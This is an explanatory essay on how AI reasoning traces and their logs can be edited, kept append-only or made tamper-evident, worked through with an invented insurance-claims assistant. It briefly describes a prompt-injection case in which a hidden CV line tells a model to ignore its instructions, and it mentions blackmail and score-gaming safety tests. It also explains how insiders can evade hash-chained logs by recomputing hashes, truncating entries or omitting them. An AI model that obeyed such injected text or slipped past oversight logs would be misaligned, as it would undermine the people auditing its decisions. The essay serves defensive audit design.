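# Should AI Reasoning Traces Be Editable, Append-Only or Tamper-Evident?

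## What a reasoning trace is and who can change it

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes while working towards an answer. Current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write one before replying to a hard question, and often write more between actions such as searching a database or running a program. The model continues from this text, so the text shapes the answer. People also read it later to find out why the model did what it did. These two uses conflict when somebody wants to change the text.

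Take an invented case. A home insurer runs a claims assistant built on a language model. A policyholder reports water damage through the insurer's website, and the assistant makes four entries:

1. It reads the claim.
2. It reasons that the damage looks like a covered burst pipe.
3. It looks up the policy.
4. It refuses the claim.

The policyholder complains, and an employee at the insurer wants to reword entry two because it seems inconsistent with entry four. The employee may honestly want to prevent a misunderstanding, since entry two was a first guess that a stranger could mistake for a finding, or may want to win the dispute. Whether the insurer should be able to make the change depends largely on which copy of entry two the employee has opened.

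### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text it is given, called the context. The context holds the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or search results, and whatever the model has already written. Its maximum size is the context window, which OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines as the most tokens a single request can use, including input, output and reasoning. Reasoning can fill a fair part of the window, since it can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

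Since the trace is part of the context, each line affects what the model writes next. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, the answer is 21. If someone changed the 147 before the model wrote the second line, the model would continue from a wrong number.

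*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence on three models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Qwen3. The researchers asked for ranked lists on which one item nearly always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out. Over 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of ordinary answers. After the insertion, that figure fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. The drop was smallest for DeepSeek-R1, which still named the item in 44% of answers when the reason was mild. The researchers chose questions with no single correct answer. An insertion might have less effect on a calculation, which does have one.

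Some sentences in a trace may not affect the answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cautions that when written reasoning improves answers, the cause could be the words, the extra computation used to produce them, or internal states that the words help to organise. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a way to look for sentences that have no effect, by cutting a trace off after each sentence, making the model answer at once, and checking whether it is already confident of the answer it gives after the full trace. Changing a sentence that comes after the model has become confident might not change the answer. So nobody can tell just by reading entry two whether different wording would have changed the decision on the claim.

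### How the history gets back to the model

Operators use a provider's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Many of these APIs keep no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as "stateless" by default, meaning the operator's software resends the full conversation with each request.

In the insurer's case, this happens partway through the claim. The insurer's software sends the claim to the model, and the model returns some reasoning and a request to look up the policy. The software looks it up, adds the policy text to the end of the history (instructions, claim, reasoning, lookup request), and sends everything back to the model, which writes the refusal. The insurer's software therefore holds the whole history between entry three and entry four.

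At this point, the software can change the history by dropping, shortening or rewording a message, or by adding one that the model never wrote. Providers openly allow this for ordinary messages. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages, and OpenAI shows them how, using an example where the developer writes the assistant's "Who's there?" in a knock-knock joke. The rules for reasoning are stricter. While a model is using tools, Anthropic requires operators to return its reasoning complete and unmodified, in a sealed form that they cannot read.

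Operators can also let the provider store the working history. OpenAI offers stored conversations that later requests can refer to, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which it deletes within an hour of their last use. Either arrangement shifts most of the control over the history from the operator to the provider.

When someone edits a trace matters as much as who can edit it. An edit to entry two before the model writes entry four could change the decision. After the refusal, an edit can change only what people believe about the decision, unless the insurer reopens the claim and sends the edited history back to the model.

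### Three copies of the same reasoning

Entry two can exist as a raw trace, as a summary and as part of a stored log, and different people hold each version.

The raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model generated it. It originates on the computers that run the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives operators a readable copy, but operators can carry an encrypted version from one request to the next. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini models. Operators cannot reword the reasoning because they cannot read it, but they can sometimes leave it out. Anthropic lets them omit reasoning from earlier turns when no tool use is under way. The provider can also remove reasoning. Most recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all previous turns in context, while the interface strips it out for older models. An insurer that ran a downloadable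 model on its own machines would have the raw trace in plain text and could change any word of it.

The summary is a shorter account of the reasoning for people to read. At Anthropic, a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Many Claude models return a summary only if the operator asks for one, and OpenAI's interface also makes it optional. The summary is ordinary text, so the operator can reword it before showing it to anyone. A reworded summary would mislead the policyholder who reads it but would not change the model's own working material.

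The stored log is the copy kept for later inspection, and there may be more than one. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, though developers can turn this off. Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days. Operators usually keep their own logs, and users sometimes have one too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, writes session transcripts to the user's computer as plain text. According to Anthropic, only the operating system's file permissions protect these files, and users can delete them by hand.

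The table shows what each party could do to the three copies when the insurer uses a provider's closed model and keeps its own log.

| Party | Raw trace | Summary | Insurer's stored log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Controls it, and decides how much stays in context | Produces it, and could change how | No access, unless it hosts the log |
| Operator (the insurer) | Can sometimes withhold it, but cannot read or reword it | Can reword or hide it before display | Can change it, unless the log's design prevents this |
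| User (the policyholder) | No access | Can change only a personal copy | No access |
| Outsider (say, a plumber whose report the model reads) | Can influence what the model writes | Can influence it through the raw trace | Can get text into it, but cannot change it later |
| The model | Writes it, and can add to it but not go back | No access | Can change it only if its tools can write to the log's location |

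Unlike the others who can change a trace, an outsider interferes before any record exists. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. The model may comply because it predicts the next token from all of the text together, with no firm boundary between its instructions and the material it is working on. A plumber's report in the insurer's claim could contain a similar hidden line, and the trace would then be intact even though someone else had steered the reasoning it records.

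Whether a model can change its own trace depends on where the operator stores it and what the operator permits the model to do. A programming assistant with permission to edit files could presumably edit plain-text transcripts stored on the same computer, while a claims assistant that can only look up policies could not.

With a closed model, the "entry two" that the insurer's employee sees is most likely a summary saved in the insurer's own log. If the employee rewords it, the provider's raw trace stays the same, but the policyholder cannot compare the two.

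### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A hash function computes a short fingerprint from a text of any length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Suppose a regulator received the fingerprint of entry two on the day of the refusal. Months later, it could compute the fingerprint of the text the insurer handed over, and a mismatch would reveal the rewording. The check does not work if the insurer holds the only copy of the fingerprint, because the person who rewords the entry can compute a new one.

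A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a secret key. Software computes the signature from that key and the text's hash, and anyone can check it with a matching key that the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that the text has not changed since signing (integrity) and that it came from the holder of the key (authenticity). The holder can still sign a second version. If the insurer signs its own log, the signature protects the log against outsiders but does little to reassure a policyholder who distrusts the insurer.

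Encryption turns text into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Encryption alone does not reveal tampering, so modern schemes usually add a check that makes decryption fail if the data has been altered. The name of Anthropic's "signature" field can mislead, because the field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The company's servers use it to verify that Claude produced the reasoning sent back to them.

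None of these tools can show that a trace is complete. If the insurer's software never recorded the policy lookup, the remaining entries could still pass every integrity check. The tools also cannot show that a trace is faithful, meaning that the reasoning in entry two reflects what produced the refusal.

### Working input and evidence

A trace that serves as working input should improve the model's next step, and that often requires changing the trace. Long tasks outgrow the context window, so software summarises older material or removes old search results and reasoning. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), an engineering article about the company's hosted service for long-running tasks, warns that such cuts can cause failures because it is hard to know what later steps will need. An operator may also want to remove a mistake or a planted instruction before the model builds on it.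 If nothing in the context could ever be changed, a wrong guess would stay in the model's input for the rest of the task.

A trace used as evidence, by contrast, needs to stay as it was first written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that reasoning in human language gives people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute lists reading this reasoning among the ways developers now oversee their models, though it warns that text-based reasoning may not last. David C suggests that operators consider logging a model's full input and output to catch attacks. All of these people need the original text. If the insurer can edit entry two first, they will read the insurer's preferred version instead of what the assistant wrote.

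One solution is to keep the log separate from the model's context and apply different rules to each. In the service that Anthropic describes, an append-only log outside the context window records the events of a run, while separate software can trim or rearrange those events before the model receives them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that the log covers every model call, tool call and result, so that someone can reconstruct a whole run from it. However, this separation can mislead an auditor. Suppose the insurer's software had cut entry two from the context before the model wrote its refusal. The log would still correctly show that the assistant wrote entry two. Unless the log also kept the exact text of each request to the model, the auditor would wrongly assume that the request behind the refusal had included entry two.

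## Editable, append-only, versioned and tamper-evident records

A log can be append-only for some people and editable for others. An insurer's claims software may prevent staff from rewording an entry, while the administrator of the underlying database can overwrite any row. A usable definition therefore has to specify whose changes it covers, and tamper-evidence also requires a second person to check for changes.

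### What each term means

For a given person, a record is:

- *editable* if the person can change or delete existing content, and the old wording disappears;
- *append-only* if the person can add entries, but the operations open to them do not let them change, delete or reorder existing ones;
- *versioned* if the person can change content, and the system keeps every earlier version;
- *tamper-evident* if the person may be able to change the record, but a particular checker, holding particular evidence, can detect the change;
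- *tamper-resistant* if permissions, locks or special hardware make changes hard for the person.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a 2026 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for records about software, also counts reordering entries as a breach of the append-only rule. If someone swapped entries three and four of the insurer's log, the assistant would appear to have refused the claim before reading the policy.

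A lock on a filing cabinet resists tampering, while a paper seal across the drawer makes it evident. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach concede that resistance might be impossible when insiders have high-level access to the logging system, but argue that a good design should still guarantee detection.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a "chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions" that links technical choices to the people answerable for them. Such a trail would show which version of the claims assistant was running on the day of the refusal and who had approved it. The paper also calls for immutable entries, which it explains as "tamper evident or read only". These two guarantees are easy to confuse, but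 they are different. If someone changes a tamper-evident entry, a checker can detect the change. Ordinary users cannot change a read-only entry, but an administrator may be able to do so undetected.

### For whom, and who checks

Crosby and Wallach's definition of a tamper-evident log requires auditing. In their model, many clients send events to an untrusted logger, and auditors check the logger. For the insurer, the client would be the assistant's software, the logger would be the insurer's log server, and the regulator could be an auditor. After each new event, the logger publishes a signed fingerprint of the whole log so far. Auditors can then demand proof that a certain entry is still there, and that today's log extends yesterday's without altering it. At least one auditor has to be honest. If the logger's operator knows that nobody will check a particular fingerprint, the operator can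 change the entries behind it, so Crosby and Wallach conclude that such a log is not tamper-evident. An insurer could therefore install all the right software and still not have a tamper-evident log if nobody audits it.

The answer can also depend on when the tampering starts. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), assume that a logging machine is honest until an attacker breaks in. They try to protect entries written before the break-in. The attacker can falsify later entries unless a remote server or protected hardware keeps renewing the machine's keys. This helps an insurer that fears hackers, but it does much less for a policyholder who distrusts the insurer, because the insurer has controlled the machine from the beginning.

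In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead rank the integrity of a log on a single scale: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so a reworded entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it can give the wrong order in a dispute. It ranks a log signed with the insurer's own key above a plain append-only log on the regulator's computers, even though the insurer could sign a replacement for the first and could not alter the second.

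Anchoring a log means depositing its fingerprint with an outsider, so that people other than the log's operator can verify it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several ways of doing this in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Without an anchor, only the operator can verify the log. With a timestamping service, people who hold the service's certificates can too, provided both sides of a dispute agreed beforehand to trust it. With a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company runs, anyone who has the entry and its proof can check them. An insurer and its regulator could easily agree on a timestamping service in advance, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that in such cases it may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

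### Combining the regimes

These regimes can be combined. The insurer could let staff reword entry two, keep every version, and send the fingerprint of each version to the regulator. The record would then be editable for staff, versioned, and tamper-evident to the regulator.

Append-only records also allow corrections. Under the IETF standard, an organisation that changes its mind about a piece of software registers a new statement, which can supersede the old one without erasing it. The insurer's employee could do the same by adding a fifth entry: "Entry two was a first guess, made before the policy lookup." This would address the worry that a stranger might mistake entry two for a finding, as long as the software shows both entries together.

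Tamper-evident records need not be permanent either. Crosby and Wallach describe a log whose operator can delete old events under an agreed rule and then prove that nothing else was deleted.

### Four properties of a record

The regimes limit what people can do to a record. An auditor also wants to know whether the record has changed since someone wrote it (integrity), whether it came from the source it names (authenticity), whether it holds everything the system should have recorded (completeness), and whether its reasoning reflects what produced the answer (faithfulness). A record can have any one of these properties without the other three.

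A log can have perfect integrity even if an employee invented a misleading entry two, labeled it as the assistant's, and left out the policy lookup, as long as nobody changed the log afterwards.

A record can be authentic but lack the other properties. Suppose the software never logged the lookup, the reasoning in entry two had no bearing on the refusal, and the insurer later deleted half of that entry's sentences. The remaining sentences would still be authentic because they came from the assistant. A signature over the whole entry would fail verification, but separate signatures on each remaining sentence would pass.

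A log could be complete but have none of the other properties. It might have captured all four entries under the wrong model's name, an employee might then have reworded entry two, and the reasoning might have played no part in the decision. Similarly, an employee's rough note could be faithful but have none of the other properties. The employee might have revised it twice, filed it as the assistant's own words and forgotten to mention the lookup, but still have given the true reason for the refusal.

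The table assumes that each regime really does hold for the person who wants to make the change.

| Regime | Integrity | Authenticity | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable | No protection | No protection | No protection | No effect |
| Append-only | Existing entries stay as they are | Only if the log verifies who adds each entry | Recorded entries stay, but nobody has to add a missing one | No effect |
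| Versioned | The original wording survives | Only if the system verifies who wrote each version | Keeps overwritten text, but not text that nobody saved | No effect |
| Tamper-evident | The checker can detect a change | Only if the check also covers the source, as a signature does | The checker cannot see what nobody recorded | No effect |
| Tamper-resistant | Changes take more effort, and may go unnoticed | Forging an existing entry takes more effort | No protection against omissions | No effect |

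The last column would be the same under any storage rule, because faithfulness depends on how the model reached its answer, which happens before anyone stores the trace.

### An administrator recomputes the hashes

Suppose the insurer's log is hash-chained and an administrator rewords entry two. Entry three now contains the wrong hash, so the administrator recomputes it, and then the hash in entry four. The chain is consistent again, so a regulator who receives only the log will find nothing wrong.

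The administrator could edit the log, even if it was append-only for claims staff. A regulator with no outside evidence could not have detected the edit, so the log was not tamper-evident to them. Entry two has lost its integrity, and also its authenticity, because the new wording still carries the assistant's name. A version history would not have helped if the administrator could also rewrite the old versions.

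Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a similar attack on a log of 10,000 events. They created ten internally consistent rival versions, each splitting off at a different point. Checking the hash chain detected none of them, while comparison with anchored fingerprints detected all ten. Their system sends a fingerprint after each batch of events, so an administrator who acts before the batch closes can still go undetected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves a gap of 100 seconds. A claims department that logs 100 events a day would have a gap of a whole day unless it also sent fingerprints at fixed times.

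### The last entry disappears

If someone deletes entry four, the refusal, entries one to three still match each other because no later entry held its hash. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, since an intruder would want to remove the most recent events. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted single entries at ten positions, the hash chain detected nine of the changes and missed the one to the final entry. Storing a fingerprint of each finished batch allowed them to detect that change too, although they note that an attacker who controls the machine could still cut off the end of the log unless a copy exists elsewhere.

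A hash chain alone cannot rule out truncation, although Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay one to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Their sample program reports how many events it checked and where it found the first mismatch. Here it would report three events and no mismatch, so an auditor would have to know already that there should be four. However, their design allows for outside timestamping, which could reveal the truncation.

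This log was not append-only for the person who deleted the entry, and it was not tamper-evident to an auditor who did not know its length. The three surviving entries are intact, but the log as a whole has lost its integrity. The policyholder's refusal letter would probably expose this deletion. If the last entry had been an internal note from a reviewer who thought the refusal was wrong, there would be no letter to expose its deletion.

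### The reasoning never reaches the log

In the next case, the insurer's software sends entries one, three and four to the log but never sends entry two. Every hash matches, and nobody has edited or deleted anything. No regime has failed, but the log is incomplete. As *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) puts it, "a line never written leaves no gap in a chain". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

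Reasoning can go missing without bad intent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two programs wrote to one log at the same time, 9.66% of records vanished without an error message, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. NovaFabric, a recorder described in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), drops events when it cannot reach its storage, because its designers did not want logging to hold up the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that a model proposed but not its chain of thought, arguing that traces vary between models, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may fall under a provider's contractual ban on logging.

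One remedy is to require a record before an action can proceed. *No Decision Without a Record* mentions a draft standard that requires an entry before any high-risk action. The insurer could likewise block the refusal letter until the log confirmed receipt of entry two, though claims would then halt whenever the log was down. Outsiders can also push organizations to keep records. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of logs built for public scrutiny, gives the example of web browsers that reject a website's security certificate if it does not appear in a public log. This gives the companies that issue certificates a strong reason to log them.

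It is much harder to work out afterwards what is missing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* compares several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions went unlogged. With two logs alone, the estimated range contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and useful estimates also required a record of the state the agent left behind. An unlogged policy lookup might still show up in the policy database's access records, but unlogged reasoning leaves no such trace, so the provider may have the only copy.

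The law does not clearly fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that the Act's logging article does not specify which records would settle a disputed claim about an agent, or who must write them.

### A true entry beside a changed question

Finally, suppose the insurer leaves its log alone and sends the regulator an extract. The extract quotes word for word the finding in entry two that the damage looked like a covered burst pipe, alongside a copy of the policyholder's claim form. The original form described a pipe that burst overnight, but the copy describes one that had leaked for months. Entry two now looks like a careless mistake that the refusal corrected.

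Entry two would still match its fingerprint, and its signature would still verify. The entry has kept its integrity and authenticity, so whatever regime protected it worked. But the exchange as a whole has lost its integrity, because the claim form was editable and nothing tied it to the reasoning. The log was also incomplete if it never recorded the wording of the claim.

The insurer could prevent this by computing one fingerprint over the claim and the reasoning together. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for signed records of conversations with AI agents, puts messages, tool calls and reasoning traces in a single record. The regulator would still have to ask for the whole record, or for proof that the extract matches it. Hicks treats control over what gets released as a separate threat from tampering with the log.

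### From tamper-evident to trustworthy

In the policyholder's dispute, a trustworthy trace would be one that the regulator could rely on to explain the refusal. Being tamper-evident shows that a trace is trustworthy only if several further premises hold.

Someone independent must also have run the check, using a fingerprint that the insurer could not replace. The text must also have been genuine when it entered the log. The insurer's software sits between the model and the log, so it could reword entry two on the way, and the log would then preserve the insurer's wording. Hicks makes this point with the example of a business that logs its own salaries to show whether it pays people fairly. The log can work as designed even if the figures are false. The IETF standard likewise states that registering a statement proves only who issued it.

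The log must also contain enough context to answer the regulator's question. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email or that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from this log whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them, however well the log is protected.

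The reasoning must also be faithful. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The insurer's log could prove that entry two came before the refusal without showing that it influenced the decision.

Tamper-evidence is still worth having. Nian and colleagues call integrity foundational, because an auditor cannot rely on any other quality of a record that somebody may have secretly rewritten. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that tamper-evidence helps an accuser more than it helps the company that keeps the log. Suppose the insurer tells the regulator that its assistant never opens customers' medical files, which it is not permitted to open. A single authentic entry showing that it opened one would refute the claim, but the lack of such an entry would not prove it, since the software might never have recorded the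 access. To confirm the claim, the regulator would need complete access records from an independent company that hosts the medical files.

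## Reasons to edit a trace, and what edits do to the answer

Tamper-evidence protects a record after the event, but someone may have a good reason to change the reasoning while the model is still working. Suppose the insurer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, so its staff can edit the reasoning. In entry two, the assistant misreads the claim form and writes that the pipe burst on 12 June instead of 12 January. The policy expired in March, so the wrong date would lead the assistant to refuse the claim. A claims handler notices the mistake before the assistant writes the refusal, changes "June" to "January" and lets the assistant continue.

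The case for allowing this edit has three premises: the trace shapes the answer, so a wrong date can cause a wrong refusal; a person can sometimes see the error; and correcting the date in place is easier or more precise than explaining the mistake in a new message or starting again. If all three hold, a ban on editing would make the assistant build on a mistake that somebody has already found.

### How much an edit changes the answer

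Hao and colleagues changed many answers by inserting a single sentence, but their questions had no single correct answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a much larger test of nine downloadable models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that each have one correct answer. Every model had already solved every problem, so a wrong answer after an edit would probably be due to the edit.

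The researchers cut each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and discarded the rest. They then made one of seven changes:

- adding a correct next step written by another model;
- rewording the whole trace up to that point while keeping its content;
- scattering random characters through the latest step until they made up a third of it;
- replacing the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia;
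- adding a wrong step;
- inserting a false mathematical fact;
- replacing the latest step with the start of some reasoning about an unrelated topic.

The same model then continued from the altered trace eight times. The researchers counted the model as recovered if at least five continuations reached the correct answer. In total, they collected about 2.9 million continuations.

Most models recovered from nearly all the changes. Changes near the start did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. In a further test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning. QwQ-32B, one of the largest models in the study, still answered 99.1% of the problems correctly, compared with 99.8% after a single wrong step. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% with one wrong step to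 45.6% with five.

Recovery often took a lot of extra text. Inserting the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by more than 200% on average at each of the five insertion points, not counting the paragraph itself. Two models that wrote over 600% more raised that average, but the median increase across the nine models was still 158%. Inserting random characters lengthened traces by 73% to 105% on average, depending on the insertion point. Operators pay for this text, so an edit can be expensive even when it doesn't change the answer.

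These results weaken the first premise for questions the model can check. The claim form is still in the context with the correct date, so the assistant might have noticed its own mistake without the handler. The same checking could undo a good edit. If the form had the wrong date and the handler knew the right one, the assistant might compare entry two with the form and change the date back. Von Recum and colleagues started from correct traces, so they measured how well models resist bad edits but not how readily they accept good ones.

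Edits probably matter more for judgement calls, such as whether a leak was sudden or gradual, because the model has no definite answer to check against. A LessWrong post, *steering models by editing their chain of thought*, reports that inserted text also changes behaviour in safety tests, including tests for blackmail and gaming a scoring system. Inserting the text at random points generally worked best, and it helped even after the researchers had optimised the model's instructions.

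### Why a harmless rewording can matter

Rewording the trace lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, even though the second model that reworded it was instructed to preserve all the information and the order of the steps.

The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt about the reasoning so far, compared with about 7% in the reworded traces. When the models continued from the reworded traces, the figure stayed low, at about 8%. After the other changes, doubt instead rose sharply, then returned to its usual level within about five sentences.

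Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. A sentence beginning "Wait" is usually followed by a check, and a model that continues from confident text tends to keep writing confidently, so it checks less and stops sooner. Rewording shortened the traces of seven of the nine models by 22% to 62%. This explanation does not account for the other two models, which wrote more than three times as much as before.

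The researchers also tried to restore doubt by adding the word "Wait" after each edit to the traces for the logic problems. For edits made 10% of the way through, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the inserted text was about an unrelated topic, but by only 3 points when the trace had been reworded. Missing doubt is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rewording also changed everything the model had written so far, while most of the other edits changed one step. Some rewrites may also have lost content, since a model that compared samples of them with the originals judged 92% to 98% equivalent, depending on the subject.

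An employee who tidies entry two could do similar damage by shortening "This looks like a burst pipe, but wait, I should check the date" to "This is a burst pipe." The new version is easier to read, but the assistant may never check the date. The edit could also mislead people. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an online study with 68 participants, found that expressions of certainty in a model's reasoning increased readers' trust.

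### Whether people can find the error

The second premise is the weakest, at least for ordinary users. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) asked 80 people to check a model's solutions to four maths word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. Participants could comment on a faulty step, and the model would keep the earlier steps and rewrite the rest. One group saw ordinary reasoning, while the other saw reasoning divided into self-contained, linked steps.

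People found the divided version easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). They were no better at judging the solutions, classifying 62% correctly against 68% for the group with ordinary reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 80 participants, 43 never correctly identified a wrong solution, so they had no chance to correct one. The divided reasoning was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out its advantages.

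*Explaining Too Much?* (2026) similarly found that people who saw a downloadable model's full reasoning did worse on their task than people who saw only its answer. Summaries did not affect performance but made people trust the model more. Participants in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done. Layout may matter, however. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive layouts helped people detect errors.

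People may not edit a trace even when they can. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, an interface that turns a trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, change or delete branches, and the software sometimes pauses for them to answer a question. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text version to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food. They felt more in control with Hippo (5.75 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale) and more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69 on the same scale). Their satisfaction with the final answer did not differ significantly.

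Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo prompted them to. With the plain-text version, only four added their own experiences or opinions. One explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." The dilemmas had no correct answers, and Pang and colleagues do not claim that the edits made the model more accurate.

The most encouraging result comes from *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026), a system that divides a model's reasoning into editable parts, such as assumptions and consequences, and links each claim to evidence for or against it. Thirteen people used it for one business decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another. Raters who did not know which tool a person had used preferred the written justifications produced with Criticality. But the system also supplied evidence and advice, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from editing.

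The insurer's handler is better placed than most of these participants to catch an error, because the handler can compare the trace with the claim form and the date is clearly right or wrong. A subtle mistake in how the assistant interpreted the policy would be much harder to spot.

### Whether editing beats a follow-up message

The evidence that editing helps is stronger once someone has found an error. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of correcting a model's step-by-step answers. In one, the user sent a message explaining the mistake and the model wrote a new answer. In the other, the user corrected the faulty passage, deleted whatever depended on it, and let the model continue from there. Editing produced more correct answers on all five problem sets and used fewer tokens.

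Choi and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which software corrected the passage but sent the corrected answer as a new message, leaving the whole conversation in place. The table shows the percentage of questions that two small models solved after nine rounds of correction.

| Problems and model | Before correction | Follow-up message | Corrected answer sent as a message | Edit in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
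| Graduate-level science, Qwen | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| Graduate-level science, Gemma | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Hard maths, Qwen | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| Hard maths, Gemma | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

On the science questions, most of the benefit came from giving the model a corrected passage instead of a comment about the mistake, which an operator could do without deleting anything. On the maths problems, most or all of the benefit came from removing the old text and continuing from the correction.

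These experiments used models that do not produce a separate reasoning trace, and another model acted as the expert, usually with access to the correct answer. The editing software was also unreliable, editing appropriately only 40.6% of the time on the hard maths problems with Gemma. Choi and colleagues suggest that real experts would make cleaner edits and get better results. That seems plausible, although real experts do not usually have the correct answer in advance.

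In a smaller test, 15 researchers improved AI-written summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above messaging on every question, with the clearest gap in how tired they felt, and rated a mixture of the two highest. Messages sometimes caused the model to change passages nobody had complained about. Editing was less useful when people knew something was wrong but not how to fix it.

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to the reasoning itself. A model solved 54% of 20,000 difficult science and maths problems at the first attempt. One round of follow-up messages raised this to 65%, while one round of edits raised it to 75%. After four rounds, the figures were 80% and 87%. Editing used about 40% fewer tokens than follow-up messages, though the follow-up method resent the full conversation each time. Most of the "users" were again software with access to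 worked solutions.

The Deep Interaction software highlights the user's edit, hides numbers elsewhere in the reasoning, removes most of what came after the edit, and has another model tidy the result before sending it with the original question. Without these steps, the text could be so similar to the first attempt that the model repeated its mistake. When the researchers switched off the highlighting, hiding and removing, the success rate of corrections fell by 23%.

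Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may also follow a wrong correction and then justify it. This seems to conflict with the recoveries that von Recum and colleagues observed, but Deep Interaction marks the edit as important, while von Recum's team slipped their changes in unmarked. A model may be more inclined to obey a correction that it can identify as one. (Whether models can recognise unmarked edits is a separate question.)

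Neither study's main comparison included the simplest alternative, adding the missing fact to the original question and starting again. That might work just as well as editing for a four-entry claim with one wrong date. Editing is more useful when the model has done hours of correct work before the mistake.

### Shortening, removing and passing on reasoning

Apart from correcting traces, operators probably edit them most often to shorten them, since a long task can outgrow the context window. Summarizing a trace rewords it, so a summary could remove doubts that the model would otherwise have acted on. Software that shortens entry two should therefore keep "I have not checked the date" even if it cuts almost everything else.

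Shortening can help as well as harm. When Choi and colleagues removed the older messages from conversations about logic puzzles, the models became worse at keeping what they had already got right, but two of the three became better at fixing errors that the latest message had not mentioned.

Deleting a secret or personal data from one entry may leave copies elsewhere. Suppose the assistant has copied the policyholder's bank details into entry two. The handler can delete them there, but they may also appear in the claim form, a later summary or the draft reply. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) says its proposed editing tool would have to search all the remaining material for restatements of anything the user removed.

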